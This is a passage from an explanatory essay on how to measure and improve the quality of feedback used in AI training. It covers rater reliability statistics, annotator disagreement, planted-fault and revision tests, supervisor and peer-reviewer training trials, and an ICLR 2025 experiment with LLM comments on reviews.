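Rater severity may not explain the whole change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater should have lowered every source's average by about the same amount. A simpler statistical model with no adjustment for raters had already moved one of the human-feedback models up to second place. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate model for each source because they could not estimate a joint one, so the final ranking depends on the 19 scales being comparable.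 They present the work as a proof of concept. It gives good reason to check whether a ranking changes after adjusting for raters, but doesn't establish which of these rankings is right.

### What a separation reliability of 0.95 means

Johnson and colleagues used a model from the same family for the Feedback Quality Instrument. The educators' scores, as estimated by the model, had a separation reliability of 0.95. The researchers took this to mean that the ratings could distinguish at least four levels of skill.

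This figure describes the reliability of educators' scores, each of which combined 24 items and the judgements of four to six raters, after the model had adjusted for rater severity. It does not measure the agreement between two raters or the reliability of one. One rater was much harsher than the others, which would lower absolute agreement but needn't lower separation reliability much.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough idea of what one rater alone might achieve, where *R* is the reliability of *k* raters together:

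reliability of one rater = *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*)

There were 174 sets of ratings for 36 videos, or about 4.8 raters per video, so the formula gives about 0.80. The true figure is probably lower, because the model treats a rater's 24 item scores as separate pieces of evidence, but a rater with a good general impression of an educator may raise them all.

Nearly every educator appeared in only one video, so the 0.95 is also closer to the reliability of scoring one critique than of ranking providers. Anyone using the instrument to select educators would need to record several sessions for each.

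### How often AI feedback providers agree

Most published figures from AI training show how far feedback providers agree about model answers, not how well quality raters can score the feedback.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, provides an early example of human feedback data. According to Dsouza and Kovatchev, labellers judged several answers to each prompt, and the team turned each set into comparisons between every possible pair. Four answers yield six comparisons, and nine yield 36. These comparisons aren't independent, because a labeller who misreads one answer may get several of them wrong. Agreement calculated over thousands of comparisons can therefore rest on far fewer separate judgements.

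For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, four people with university degrees compared each pair of answers. The average agreement between one person and the others was 67.0%, and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% depending on the type of task.

Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 items from a data set by the AI company Anthropic. Each item had two possible answers. Two people scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 5, and on another occasion chose the better answer and said how much better it was. Agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons, so there was no sign that comparisons were more reliable. The instructions were deliberately vague about what "quality" meant, which probably lowered both figures.

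When Dsouza and Kovatchev left out the items with the largest disagreements, about a tenth of the data, agreement rose to 0.70 for scores and 0.72 for comparisons. They take this as evidence that the data is good overall. But removing disagreements is bound to raise agreement, even if the raters are no better. A fairer test would be to collect new judgements on the remaining items.

Disagreement about an item in one format was only weakly correlated (0.2) with disagreement about it in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the task format than on the item. But ordinary inconsistency in people's answers could produce much the same pattern. People's own preferences matched across the two formats only 60% of the time, and since nobody did the same format twice, the experiment can't show how much of the mismatch was due to the format.

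A larger study with more qualified raters, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), collected judgements on 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, chose the better report in each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, which follows almost directly from the 71.4%. When raters choose each of two options about equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5 is 0.428.

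Agreement was higher on law (0.503) and science (0.476) than on daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). The team had removed reports with obvious faults and kept the two best for each question, so the experts faced harder choices than ordinary annotators often do. Their 71.4% can't be compared directly with the 59% exact agreement on comparisons in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment, where annotators could also say that neither answer was better.

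Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for a model trained on these choices. That figure is how often two experts agree, but the model is tested against the majority choice of three experts, which is more reliable than any one expert's choice. Suppose each expert had an 83% chance of choosing the report that most experts would prefer. Two experts would then agree about 72% of the time, but the majority of three would choose that report 92% of the time, so a model that always chose it would score about 92%. The real limit depends on how evenly the experts' uncertainty is spread across the pairs of reports, but it could be well above 71.4%.

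### Disagreement that reflects values

The statistics in this section count disagreement as error, but people can disagree because they care about different things. Suppose a chatbot advises a healthy adult on fasting for three days and adds a long list of warnings. In their critiques, one provider calls the warnings essential and another calls them patronising. Both may have read the answer carefully, and each may give the same judgement a month later.

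Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of disagreement in *PluriHarms* by having the same 100 people rate 150 requests to an AI system for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. An algorithm selected the requests to include many borderline cases, so the amount of disagreement isn't typical. People who had experienced more online abuse tended to give higher ratings, while more educated people, men and political liberals tended to give lower ones.

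These traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in the ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the requests explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variance lies between requests, which limits how much traits could explain. Because each person rated each request once, it's impossible to tell from the ratings alone how much of the remaining disagreement reflects settled views and how much is chance.

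Repeating questions can help separate the two. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at PRISM, a data set in which some people had scored the same exchange with a chatbot more than once. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which no system of values explains. The team found 44 cases in which the scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classed 57% of them as "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people with no real opinion. The team selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the percentage doesn't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole data set.

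The wording of a request also affects its ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of PluriHarms requests that they considered equivalent, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The share was 5.0% for a pair of questions about executives at Goldman Sachs and 24.2% for a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls. But some annotators may have seen a real difference between the reactor requests, since one asked for a list of steps and the other for a plan.

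People may not notice when someone else changes their answer. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which the researcher secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and participants missed 91% of the swaps. This suggests that many preferences were weakly held. It doesn't prove that they were arbitrary, because someone can choose for a good reason and then forget which text they chose.

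Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, to tell unstable judgements from settled ones. A disagreement that persists when items are repeated may come from different values or from different understandings of a word such as "harmful". Interviews can help to show which. The team should rewrite the instructions if people understand the word differently. Better instructions won't make people with different values agree, so the team should keep their disagreement in the data. An average harm rating of 50 is misleading if half the people chose 0 and the other half 100.

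The same applies to quality raters. If they had to score whether a critic was right to call the fasting advice patronising, their own values would affect the score. The five-item rubric partly avoids this, because raters can agree that a critic has named a consequence even if they disagree about how much it matters.

### Tracing the figure of 18.6%

Removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, according to the abstract of Ghafouri and colleagues' paper, which uses ratings from PluriHarms. The verdicts change even though this step appears to remove error and keep real differences in values. An appendix explains the calculation.

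The team split the annotators at the median of an inconsistency measure. It then repeatedly drew five people each from the more consistent half, the less consistent half and the whole group, and took each five's majority verdict on every prompt, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with the whole group, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the five came from the more consistent half and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half.

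Keeping only the consistent half of the annotators flipped the verdicts on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. The closest the appendix comes to the abstract's 18.6% is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, but that total includes 11 prompts whose verdicts flipped when the team kept only the inconsistent annotators. Unless the abstract uses another calculation, 11.3% is the better estimate of what filtering does.

The abstract also states that filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points on the 100-point scale. In the appendix, 13.19 points is the gap between the two halves, and the more consistent half gives the higher ratings. If the halves are equal in size, removing one would shift the overall average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

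The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as child harm, with how much they vary across a random selection of prompts. But Li and colleagues deliberately included requests at every level from benign to clearly harmful, so ratings within a theme should vary. An annotator who carefully distinguishes mild requests from dangerous ones could appear less consistent than one who rates everything on the theme 90. The second annotator would also have a higher average for that theme, which might help explain why the "consistent" half was stricter.

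The flipped verdicts are good evidence that the choice of annotators affects the labels, but not that the labels became more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model.

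## Testing whether highly rated feedback is useful

Raters can agree closely about a critique and still be wrong about its value. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to convert a recipe's 350°F to Celsius, and it answers: "Subtract 32, then multiply by 2/3. That makes 212°C. In a fan oven, go about 20°C lower." The fraction should be 5/9, which gives 177°C, but the rest of the answer is sound. Two people write critiques of this answer.

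- The courteous critique: "Thank you for showing your working so clearly. There is just one slip, which is that the steps are in the wrong order. Multiply first and subtract 32 afterwards: 350 × 2/3 is 233, and 233 − 32 is 201. Please change the answer to 201°C, because at 212°C the cake might burn."
- The curt critique: "5/9, not 2/3."

The five-item rubric gives very different results depending on whether the rater checks the facts.

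| Critique | Locates | Evidence | Importance | Correction | No false fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous, taken on trust | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Courteous, after checking | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Curt, either way | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The courteous critique keeps its two points for importance because 212°C is too hot. If neither rater P nor rater Q checks the arithmetic, both give the critique full marks and agree perfectly.

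Checking ranks these two critiques correctly, but the weights are still hard to defend. A third critique could correct the fraction, prove the correction with the boiling point of water, mention the burnt cake, and then wrongly add that fan ovens need a higher setting. It would score 8, losing only the two points for a false fault. An editor who followed it would correct one error and introduce another, while an editor who followed the curt critique, which scores 6, would produce a sound answer. The extra points might be justified if the critiques were training a critique model to give reasons, but they favour the wrong critique when the goal is to repair answers.

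Developers who choose training data by rubric score rely on several claims at once:

- Quality raters apply the rubric alike.
- A provider's scores on a sample of critiques reflect their usual work.
- Critiques with higher scores lead to better revisions.
- A model trained on those critiques improves more than it would have done on others.

Specialists in educational testing call this kind of chain a validity argument, and each claim in it needs its own evidence. Rater training and reliability statistics support only the first two claims, so a team needs outcome tests for the rest.

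### Confident wording

The courteous critique persuades partly because its writer shows no doubt. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how confident wording affects people's judgement of model answers. They gave models hidden instructions to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Separate groups of crowdworkers then scored the answers' quality, marked errors in them and rated how assertive they sounded. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

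Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, perhaps because the cautious answers were shorter, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assertive.

Another result in the paper looks like a halo effect. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question. They told the raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the question, but the raters still marked these answers as less accurate. A rater who dislikes a critique's tone might likewise see more false faults in it.

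The models in this experiment are long out of date, the researchers' checks weren't fully independent of their hypothesis, and the crowdworkers rated answers rather than critiques. A team can test its own raters by writing the same false criticism twice, once with "The steps are in the wrong order" and once with "I think the steps may be in the wrong order", and randomly assigning each rater to one version. By design, the rubric gives the hedged version a point for raising the fault only as a possibility. If the confident version still gets a higher total, the raters are probably responding to its tone.

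### Planting known faults

The most direct way to test whether a provider's criticisms are true is to plant errors. The team takes sound answers, inserts one error into some of them, and mixes these with the untouched ones. OpenAI used planted bugs this way for CriticGPT, its model for criticising code. A provider scores a hit only by naming the planted error, because a vague criticism like "something is off here" would be correct for about half the answers by luck. Alleging a serious error in a sound answer counts as a false alarm.

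Suppose two providers each review 40 faulty and 40 sound answers. Recall is the share of faulty answers in which the provider found the fault. Precision is the share of the provider's alarms that were right, or hits / (hits + false alarms).

| Provider | Faults found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 4 | 75% | 88% |
| B | 36 | 20 | 90% | 64% |

B finds six more faults than A but raises 16 more false alarms. For this mixture of answers, B is the better choice only if missing a fault does more than 2.7 times (16/6) as much harm as a false alarm. That could be true of medical answers if a second person verifies every alarm. A is better if critiques go straight to an automatic reviser or into a critique model's training data, because nobody would catch B's false alarms.

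The comparison favours A more if faults are rarer in ordinary work than in the test. Among 1,000 answers of which 100 are faulty, the same rates would give A 75 hits and 90 false alarms, and B 90 hits and 450 false alarms. A's precision would fall to 45% and B's to 17%. B would find 15 more faults than A but raise 360 more false alarms, so B would be the better choice only if a missed fault were more than 24 times as harmful as a false alarm. With only 40 faulty answers in the test, B's higher recall could also be due to chance, but the difference between 4 and 20 false alarms is unlikely to be.

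A large test of this type, on model-written feedback, gives a good reason not to rely on rubric items that are easy to score. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) took 326 short stories and damaged each in three ways: by swapping two sentences, deleting one, or translating the story into German and back ten times. In one story, a family on holiday asks a stranger to take their photograph, and the repeated translation changed the next words from "They obliged" to "You hesitated". Eight language models gave feedback on the originals and the damaged copies, and three people rated each of 1,920 pieces of feedback.

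| Model | Feedback is specific to the story | Feedback would undo the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.90 | 0.46 |

Raters agreed fairly well about whether feedback was specific (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61) but much less about whether it would fix the story's biggest problem (0.33). A team that kept only its most reliable items would keep specificity and might drop the item that matters more. The two scores can also move in opposite directions. When Rashkin and colleagues gave the models a list of possible writing problems to consider, specificity fell from 0.92 to 0.84 on a scale of 0 to 1, while the score for fixing the biggest problem rose from 0.41 to 0.51.

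The experiment also shows how hard it is to know whether a planted fault makes a story worse. The models could declare a story perfect, and raters then said whether they agreed. The raters' average agreement was only 0.58 even for undamaged originals. It was 0.42 for stories with a sentence missing, which suggests that removing the sentence did not harm some of them. Experts should therefore confirm that every planted fault does harm and that every answer assumed to be sound has no faults.

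The results also depend on which faults are planted. Feedback was much more likely to undo the effects of repeated translation (0.58) than a deletion (0.37) or a swap (0.38). A provider who reliably catches wrong dates may be poor at noticing what an answer leaves out, so the planted faults should resemble those the developer's model makes.

### Revising the answer

A provider can find a fault and describe it so badly that nobody can fix it. To test for this, the team gives the critique and the answer to a reviser, who may be a person or a model, and has raters score the revision without knowing how it came about. The reviser might have fixed the answer anyway, so other revisers should work on the same answers without a critique. A third group could receive only the advice to check the answer carefully, because that alone may prompt them to look harder. Random assignment decides which reviser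 gets which version. These results are invented:

| What the reviser receives | Faulty answers fixed, of 100 | Sound answers spoiled, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 35 | 4 |
| The answer and advice to check it | 45 | 12 |
| The answer and a critique | 70 | 9 |

Revisers given the critiques repaired 70 answers, 35 more than revisers working alone and 25 more than those advised to check, so the critiques can't be credited with all 70 repairs. Revisers with critiques also spoiled five more sound answers than those working alone.

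In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to critiques written by models. They argue that a correct verdict is a poor measure of a critique's quality. They had graduate students in science and mathematics examine critiques of solutions to mathematics problems. The verdict was correct in 81.3% of the critiques, but nearly a third of these (26.0% of all critiques) analysed the solution poorly, for example by correctly rejecting it but blaming the wrong step.

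The same exercise classed another 14.6% as high-quality critiques with a wrong verdict. That figure is less meaningful because, under the study's definitions, a critique with a wrong verdict was poor only if its analysis contradicted the verdict. A critique that approved a faulty solution and praised every step therefore counted as high quality.

RealCritic contains 2,093 solutions to mathematics and science questions, and about half of the solutions are correct. A model receives a question and another model's solution, criticises the solution step by step and, if it finds an error, writes a corrected version. The model's score is the share of final answers that are correct, so a model that approved every solution would score about 50%.

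| Model | Solving the question from scratch | Critique and correction |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 55.1% |

All six models beat 50% on average, but on some subjects they did more harm than good. Qwen2.5-72B scored only 26.8% on a set of graduate-level science questions, so it must have turned many correct solutions into wrong ones. Tang and colleagues also ran a version in which every solution was wrong. That version can't detect this kind of harm because it has no correct solutions for a critic to spoil.

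The column for solving from scratch is a tougher comparison than 50%. Four of the six models would have done at least as well on average by ignoring the solution and answering the question themselves. Most of them could answer many questions correctly without any critique, so a successful correction doesn't prove that the critique helped.

This is hard to determine because the same model writes the critique and the correction. It could solve the problem from scratch and then write a critique to match. Tang and colleagues looked for this shortcut by having another model check whether the critique came before the solution and whether the correction dealt with the errors named in the critique. When people reviewed 100 cases, 98% followed the required format. But a response can follow the format even if the model didn't use the critique to produce the correction.

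A separate reviser who couldn't have solved the problem alone would make a better test. An expert will produce good revisions even after useless critiques. But if the reviser is too weak to act on a good critique, the correction may fail, so a failed correction doesn't prove that the critique was bad. Using several revisers of different ability would show how much the result depends on the reviser's ability. On multiple-choice questions, the team should also allow for guessing, since learning that one of four options is wrong raises the chance of guessing correctly from one in four to one in three.

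The final answer may also be right for the wrong reasons. That matters little to someone who only wants the oven temperature for a cake, but a critique model trained on critiques with faulty reasoning would learn that reasoning too.

### Training on the feedback

Even feedback that leads to good revisions may not improve a model much. The revision test evaluates critiques one at a time, but a model trains on thousands together. Correct judgements elsewhere in the data can outweigh many unrelated mistakes by feedback providers, but if the providers all trust confident wording, the model will be trained on the same mistake repeatedly.

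To test directly whether highly rated critiques are better for training, a team could choose a few thousand answers that each have one highly rated critique and one poorly rated one. The team then trains two copies of the same model with the same settings, one on the highly rated critiques and the other on the poorly rated ones. Using the same answers for both keeps the difficulty equal. Raters then compare the two copies on questions that neither has seen, without knowing which copy produced each result. A third copy trained on randomly chosen critiques would show whether selecting by score works better than selecting at random. Since two training runs can differ even on identical data, the team should repeat each run several times.

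Some of the fresh questions should test for suspected biases, because an improvement in style could hide a decline in accuracy. Hosking and colleagues offer some preliminary evidence of such a side effect. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models they tested whose answers people rated equally good. The models also differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that human feedback was the cause. Comparing two copies of the same model that differed only in their feedback would give a much clearer answer.

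This test is the most relevant of the three for a developer, but the least useful for finding out what to change. If the copy trained on highly rated critiques does no better, the rubric may reward the wrong things, there may be too few critiques, or the training method may use them poorly. The planted-fault and revision tests cost less and can help narrow down the cause.

### Outcomes in medical education

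Medical educators have tested whether feedback improves performance, though not whether highly rated feedback improves it more. Johnson, Weerasuria and Keating (2020), in *Effect of face-to-face verbal feedback compared with no or alternative feedback*, found 26 randomised trials with 2,307 participants. They included only trials that objectively measured performance of an observable task, and many concerned technical skills such as keyhole surgery on a simulator. After excluding trials at high risk of bias, they combined the results of eight trials, with a total of 392 participants, that compared feedback with no feedback.

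Feedback improved performance by 0.70 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.03). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received feedback did better than about 76% of those who received none. The team calls this a moderate to large effect but rates the evidence as low quality, mainly because of risk of bias in the trials and signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. The prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects to expect in a similar trial, runs from −0.06 to 1.46, so feedback might achieve nothing in some settings.

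In these trials, "feedback" included many different activities. In one trial described in the review, trainee surgeons had about four 25-minute coaching sessions, in which they watched videos of their own operations and examples of good and poor technique, so the result can't be attributed to any single behaviour on a rubric. Other trials compared one kind of feedback with another, which is more relevant here, but their designs differed too much to combine the results.

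Some weaker evidence concerns particular features of feedback. Johnson and colleagues summarise a 2012 Cochrane review of audit and feedback, in which health professionals receive figures on their past practice, such as how many tests they ordered. Compliance with recommended practice typically rose by 4.3 percentage points. The effect was about five points greater when the feedback included measurable targets and a specific action plan. *Audit and feedback effects on professional practice*, an updated review, also finds that effects vary, and suggests that feedback may work best when it helps people act on their most important problems. These findings favour including a rubric item on workable corrections, but aggregate figures on a doctor's prescribing differ greatly from a critique of one chatbot answer.

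Christina Johnson, who led the 2020 review, also led the development of the Feedback Quality Instrument. In the paper on the instrument, she and her colleagues write that "the ultimate test for feedback quality is its effect", and they leave it to future research to establish which of the 25 behaviours most influence learners. The instrument's separation reliability of 0.95 is not evidence that juniors learned more from the educators who scored highest.

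### Comparing rubric scores with outcomes

Once a team has outcomes, it can check whether providers with higher rubric scores also do better on the tests. Errors of measurement will make this relationship look weaker than it is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of outcomes)

Suppose the true correlation between providers' rubric scores and the improvement their critiques bring is 0.50. The rubric scores have a reliability of 0.77, as in the earlier example with one rating on each of ten critiques, and the measure of improvement has a reliability of 0.60. The expected observed correlation is then 0.50 × √(0.77 × 0.60), or about 0.34. A team that didn't know that measurement error lowers correlations might conclude that the rubric was of little use.

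With only one rated critique per provider, the reliability of the scores would be 0.25, and the expected correlation would drop to 0.19. Less reliable measures also require more providers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the usual 5% significance level, a team would need about 29 providers for a correlation of 0.50, about 65 for 0.34, and over 200 for 0.19.

The team can reverse the calculation to estimate the true correlation, but the estimate depends on accurate reliability figures. If these are too low, the estimate will be too high and can exceed 1. The formula also assumes that errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same person rates a critique and then the revision based on it, a taste for confident wording could raise both scores and create a correlation where none exists. Different raters should score the critique and the revision, or the team can use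 an outcome that doesn't depend on taste, such as whether the oven temperature is right.

Outcomes can also help the team set the weights. The team can use half of its critiques to check which items predict good revisions and adjust the weights, then test whether the new total predicts better in the other half. If false faults predict spoiled answers and statements of importance don't predict revision quality, the false-fault item should be worth more than its present two points. The right weights may depend on the outcome, since an editor can do without an explanation that a critique model needs to learn from.

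## Training people to give better feedback

Once a team knows which behaviours lead to better revisions, it can try to teach those behaviours. Frame-of-reference training helps quality raters score critiques consistently with one another, but feedback providers have to learn to write good critiques. In studies of clinical supervisors and journal reviewers, a few hours of teaching sometimes changed how they gave feedback. It is less certain how long the change lasts, or whether people who write better-looking feedback also judge better.

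### A training cycle

A course for people who write critiques of model answers could run like this:

1. Before hearing anything about the course, each provider critiques ten answers, some of them sound. These critiques are the baseline.
2. The trainer explains the rubric and shows critiques that earn each score, including some that look good but are wrong.
3. Providers write practice critiques alone.
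4. The trainer comments on each critique item by item, and the provider rewrites it.
5. Providers critique new answers without help.
6. Three to six months later, they critique another new set. Quality raters score all three sets in mixed order, without knowing when a provider wrote each critique.

Suppose a user asks how long it takes to drive 150 km at 60 km/h, and a chatbot answers, "150 ÷ 60 = 2.5, so allow 2 hours 50 minutes." A provider writes, "The time is wrong." If the trainer replies, "Be more specific", the provider has to guess what is missing. A comment tied to the rubric would help more, such as "You point to the right part, but you don't say which step fails or give any evidence." The provider then writes, "The conversion is wrong. Half an hour is 30 minutes, so 2.5 hours is 2 hours 30 minutes." The next practice answer should contain a different kind of mistake, or the provider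 may only learn to check conversions.

*Micro-feedback skills workshop impacts perceptions and practices of doctoral faculty* (Baseer, Degnan and colleagues, 2020) describes a workshop with most of these steps. PhD supervisors at a medical university in Peshawar spent eight hours learning to give feedback face to face. They watched videos of good feedback and then gave feedback to people trained to play students. The facilitator and the other supervisors used a checklist to comment on each attempt.

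Fourteen supervisors took part in the main study. The researchers tested a randomly chosen half before the workshop and the other half eight weeks after it, using the same scenarios and scoring rubric. Each person took the test only once, so nobody could improve by remembering it. The paper reports a "learning gain" of 56%, but this compares two groups of about seven people, and there was no untrained control group. The tests took place in the supervisors' own offices, so the assessor almost certainly knew whether the workshop had happened yet.

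### A short course for clinical supervisors

*Effectiveness of a supervisor training on quality of feedback to internal medicine residents* (Renting, Jaarsma and colleagues, 2023) tested a shorter course on more people. All 181 supervisors and 192 residents (doctors in specialist training) in the internal medicine departments of seven Dutch hospitals agreed to take part. The course lasted two and a half hours, with 8 to 12 supervisors in each session. The supervisors watched clips of doctors with patients, some from the television series *House M.D.*, and chose one or two competencies to comment on. They then practised giving the feedback to a trainer who played the resident, and the group discussed each attempt.

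Supervisors signed up for the course if they were free and interested, and once half of a department had registered, the rest became the control group. Because assignment wasn't random, the course may have attracted people who were already keen to improve.

After each ordinary feedback session, residents rated the spoken feedback on 11 items, each worth up to 7 points. They sent their ratings straight to the researchers, and trained supervisors were instructed not to tell residents about the course. This partly blinded the residents, although they might have noticed a supervisor's new habits. The table gives the average totals, out of 77.

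| Period | Untrained | Trained | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 61.47 | 60.79 | 0.62 |
| Up to 2 months after | 63.73 | 65.65 | 0.36 |
| 2 to 4 months after | 60.94 | 64.74 | 0.03 |
| 4 to 6 months after | 64.24 | 67.13 | 0.06 |

By the paper's own p-values, the trained group scored significantly higher only in the middle one of the three later periods, although Renting and colleagues describe the difference as significant in all three. When they averaged each supervisor's scores over the whole six months, the trained group scored 66.14 and the untrained group 62.72, a gap of about 0.3 points per item. They report a p-value of 0.04 for this difference, but the test statistic they give implies about 0.01. The gap didn't shrink over the six months, which is encouraging, but the researchers had usable data from only 107 of the 181 supervisors.

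The researchers also checked how complete the written feedback was. The share of forms rated "extensive" rose from 16% to 38% in the trained group and from 25% to 26% in the control group. A form was rated extensive if it mentioned strengths and points for improvement in at least two-thirds of the set competencies, so a supervisor could get this rating even if every comment was wrong. The residents' ratings have a similar limitation, because residents can say whether feedback seemed helpful and fair but may not notice when it is mistaken.

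### Courses and mentors for journal reviewers

Researchers can test how accurate reviewers are by planting errors in a paper. Schroter, Black and colleagues did this in a randomised trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004). The trial included 607 reviewers, according to a later analysis (Schroter, Black and colleagues, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008). One group attended a workshop, another received a self-study package, and a control group had no training. The training covered what editors want from reviewers and how to appraise a randomised trial.

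Each reviewer received three manuscripts, four to six months apart. The researchers scored the reviews with a validated instrument and counted how many of the major errors deliberately inserted in the manuscripts each reviewer found. The trial was single-blind. Reviewers must have known whether they had taken a course, so presumably the people scoring the reviews were blinded.

According to a summary published by ASAPbio, a scientific publishing non-profit, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the control group. Only the self-taught group scored higher for review quality, and the gain was too small to matter to editors. Neither benefit was apparent six months after the training. Measuring both outcomes is useful because a rubric score alone would not have shown the workshop group's improvement in finding errors.

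Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. They may have been right, since the manuscripts contained serious errors, but they may also have become harsher towards papers in general. The researchers would have needed to include some sound manuscripts to test for this.

*What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, a review of research on grant-giving, suggests that longer or repeated training might make such gains last. Mentoring is one way to provide it, but showed no clear benefit in a four-year trial at a journal of emergency medicine. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012) describes the trial, which randomly assigned new reviewers to receive written guidance alone or guidance and a mentor. The mentors were experienced reviewers with good records, and each mentored reviewer discussed their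 first three reviews with their mentor. The 24 mentored reviewers and 22 controls had similar scores on those three reviews (3.5 and 3.4 out of 5). Scores then declined in both groups, if anything faster among the mentored reviewers.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review of biomedical journals* combines four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and finds no effect of training on review quality. But the trials differ a lot, and all four are at high risk of bias because reviewers dropped out. The analysis also merges the *BMJ*'s workshop and self-taught groups, which would dilute any benefit of studying alone. In two comparisons, "training" meant sending reviewers the editor's rating of their review. Reviewers can learn from a rating that something was wrong, but not how to fix it, so these comparisons don't rule out a benefit from comments tied to rubric items.

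### Showing reviewers how their scores compare

Many feedback providers give scores but write no critiques, and a developer could send them figures on how they score. Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021), in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, tried this with 42 people who review funding applications for a Norwegian foundation. The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to receive either a general report or individual reports. The general report gave the number of applications in the previous round and the spread of the whole committee's scores. The individual reports also compared the reviewer's own scores with the committee's. Reviewers in the individual group received one report before they started and another ten days before the deadline, when they had finished 70% of their reviews on average and could still change them.

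The trial was double-blind: reviewers didn't know how the two kinds of report differed, and the person who ran the first analysis didn't know who had received which report. The outcome was agreement between pairs of reviewers in the same group who had assessed the same application. Individual reports made no difference to how closely the scores matched, and agreement remained very low in both groups. The group that received general reports agreed more often on whether an application was eligible. Hesselberg and colleagues measured agreement, not quality, so their results don't show whether anyone's judgement improved or declined.

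In a survey by Hesselberg and colleagues, reviewers rated the individual and general reports about equally useful, at 3.7 and 3.5 out of 5. The PhD supervisors in Peshawar also rated their workshop highly. Developers shouldn't take satisfaction with a course as evidence that it works.

Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, had better results with a short training video. They asked 75 professors of public health to score brief summaries of grant proposals, and those who had watched the video scored more accurately and consistently. However, each summary was designed to match a particular point on the scale, so the task tested whether the professors knew what each score meant, which is much easier than judging a real proposal. A feedback provider could match example answers to scores just as well and still miss a mistake in a real one.

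### The ICLR 2025 trial

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, in which an AI system gave reviewers comments on their own reviews. The researchers randomly divided the submitted papers into three equal groups. They selected none of the reviews in the first group, half in the second and all in the third to receive comments. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group.

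An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the system checked it for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 drafted comments. Other copies merged the drafts, removed mistakes and quibbles, and formatted what was left. Automatic tests then blocked comments that merely praised the reviewer or repeated the review. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see the comments, and reviewers could ignore them.

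In one example, a reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 and a particular data set.

The system posted comments on 18,946 of the selected reviews. It posted none on another 3,521, either because it rated the review good enough already (2,692) or because its comments failed the tests (829). The paper reports that less than 8% of the selected reviews went without comments, but these 3,521 are 15.7% of the selected reviews and 7.9% of all the reviews in the trial.

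Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received comments and 9.4% of reviews in the control group. The first figure leaves out reviews that Thakkar and colleagues randomly assigned to the feedback group but that received no comments. Even if reviewers updated none of those, the rate for the whole feedback group would be 22.4%, so the comments raised the update rate by at least 13 percentage points, which is still a large effect.

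The change in length depends even more on which reviews are compared:

| Reviews | Average words added |
|---|---|
| All assigned to the feedback group | 21 |
| All assigned to the control group | 7 |
| Received comments and updated | 80 |
| Received comments and not updated | 2 |

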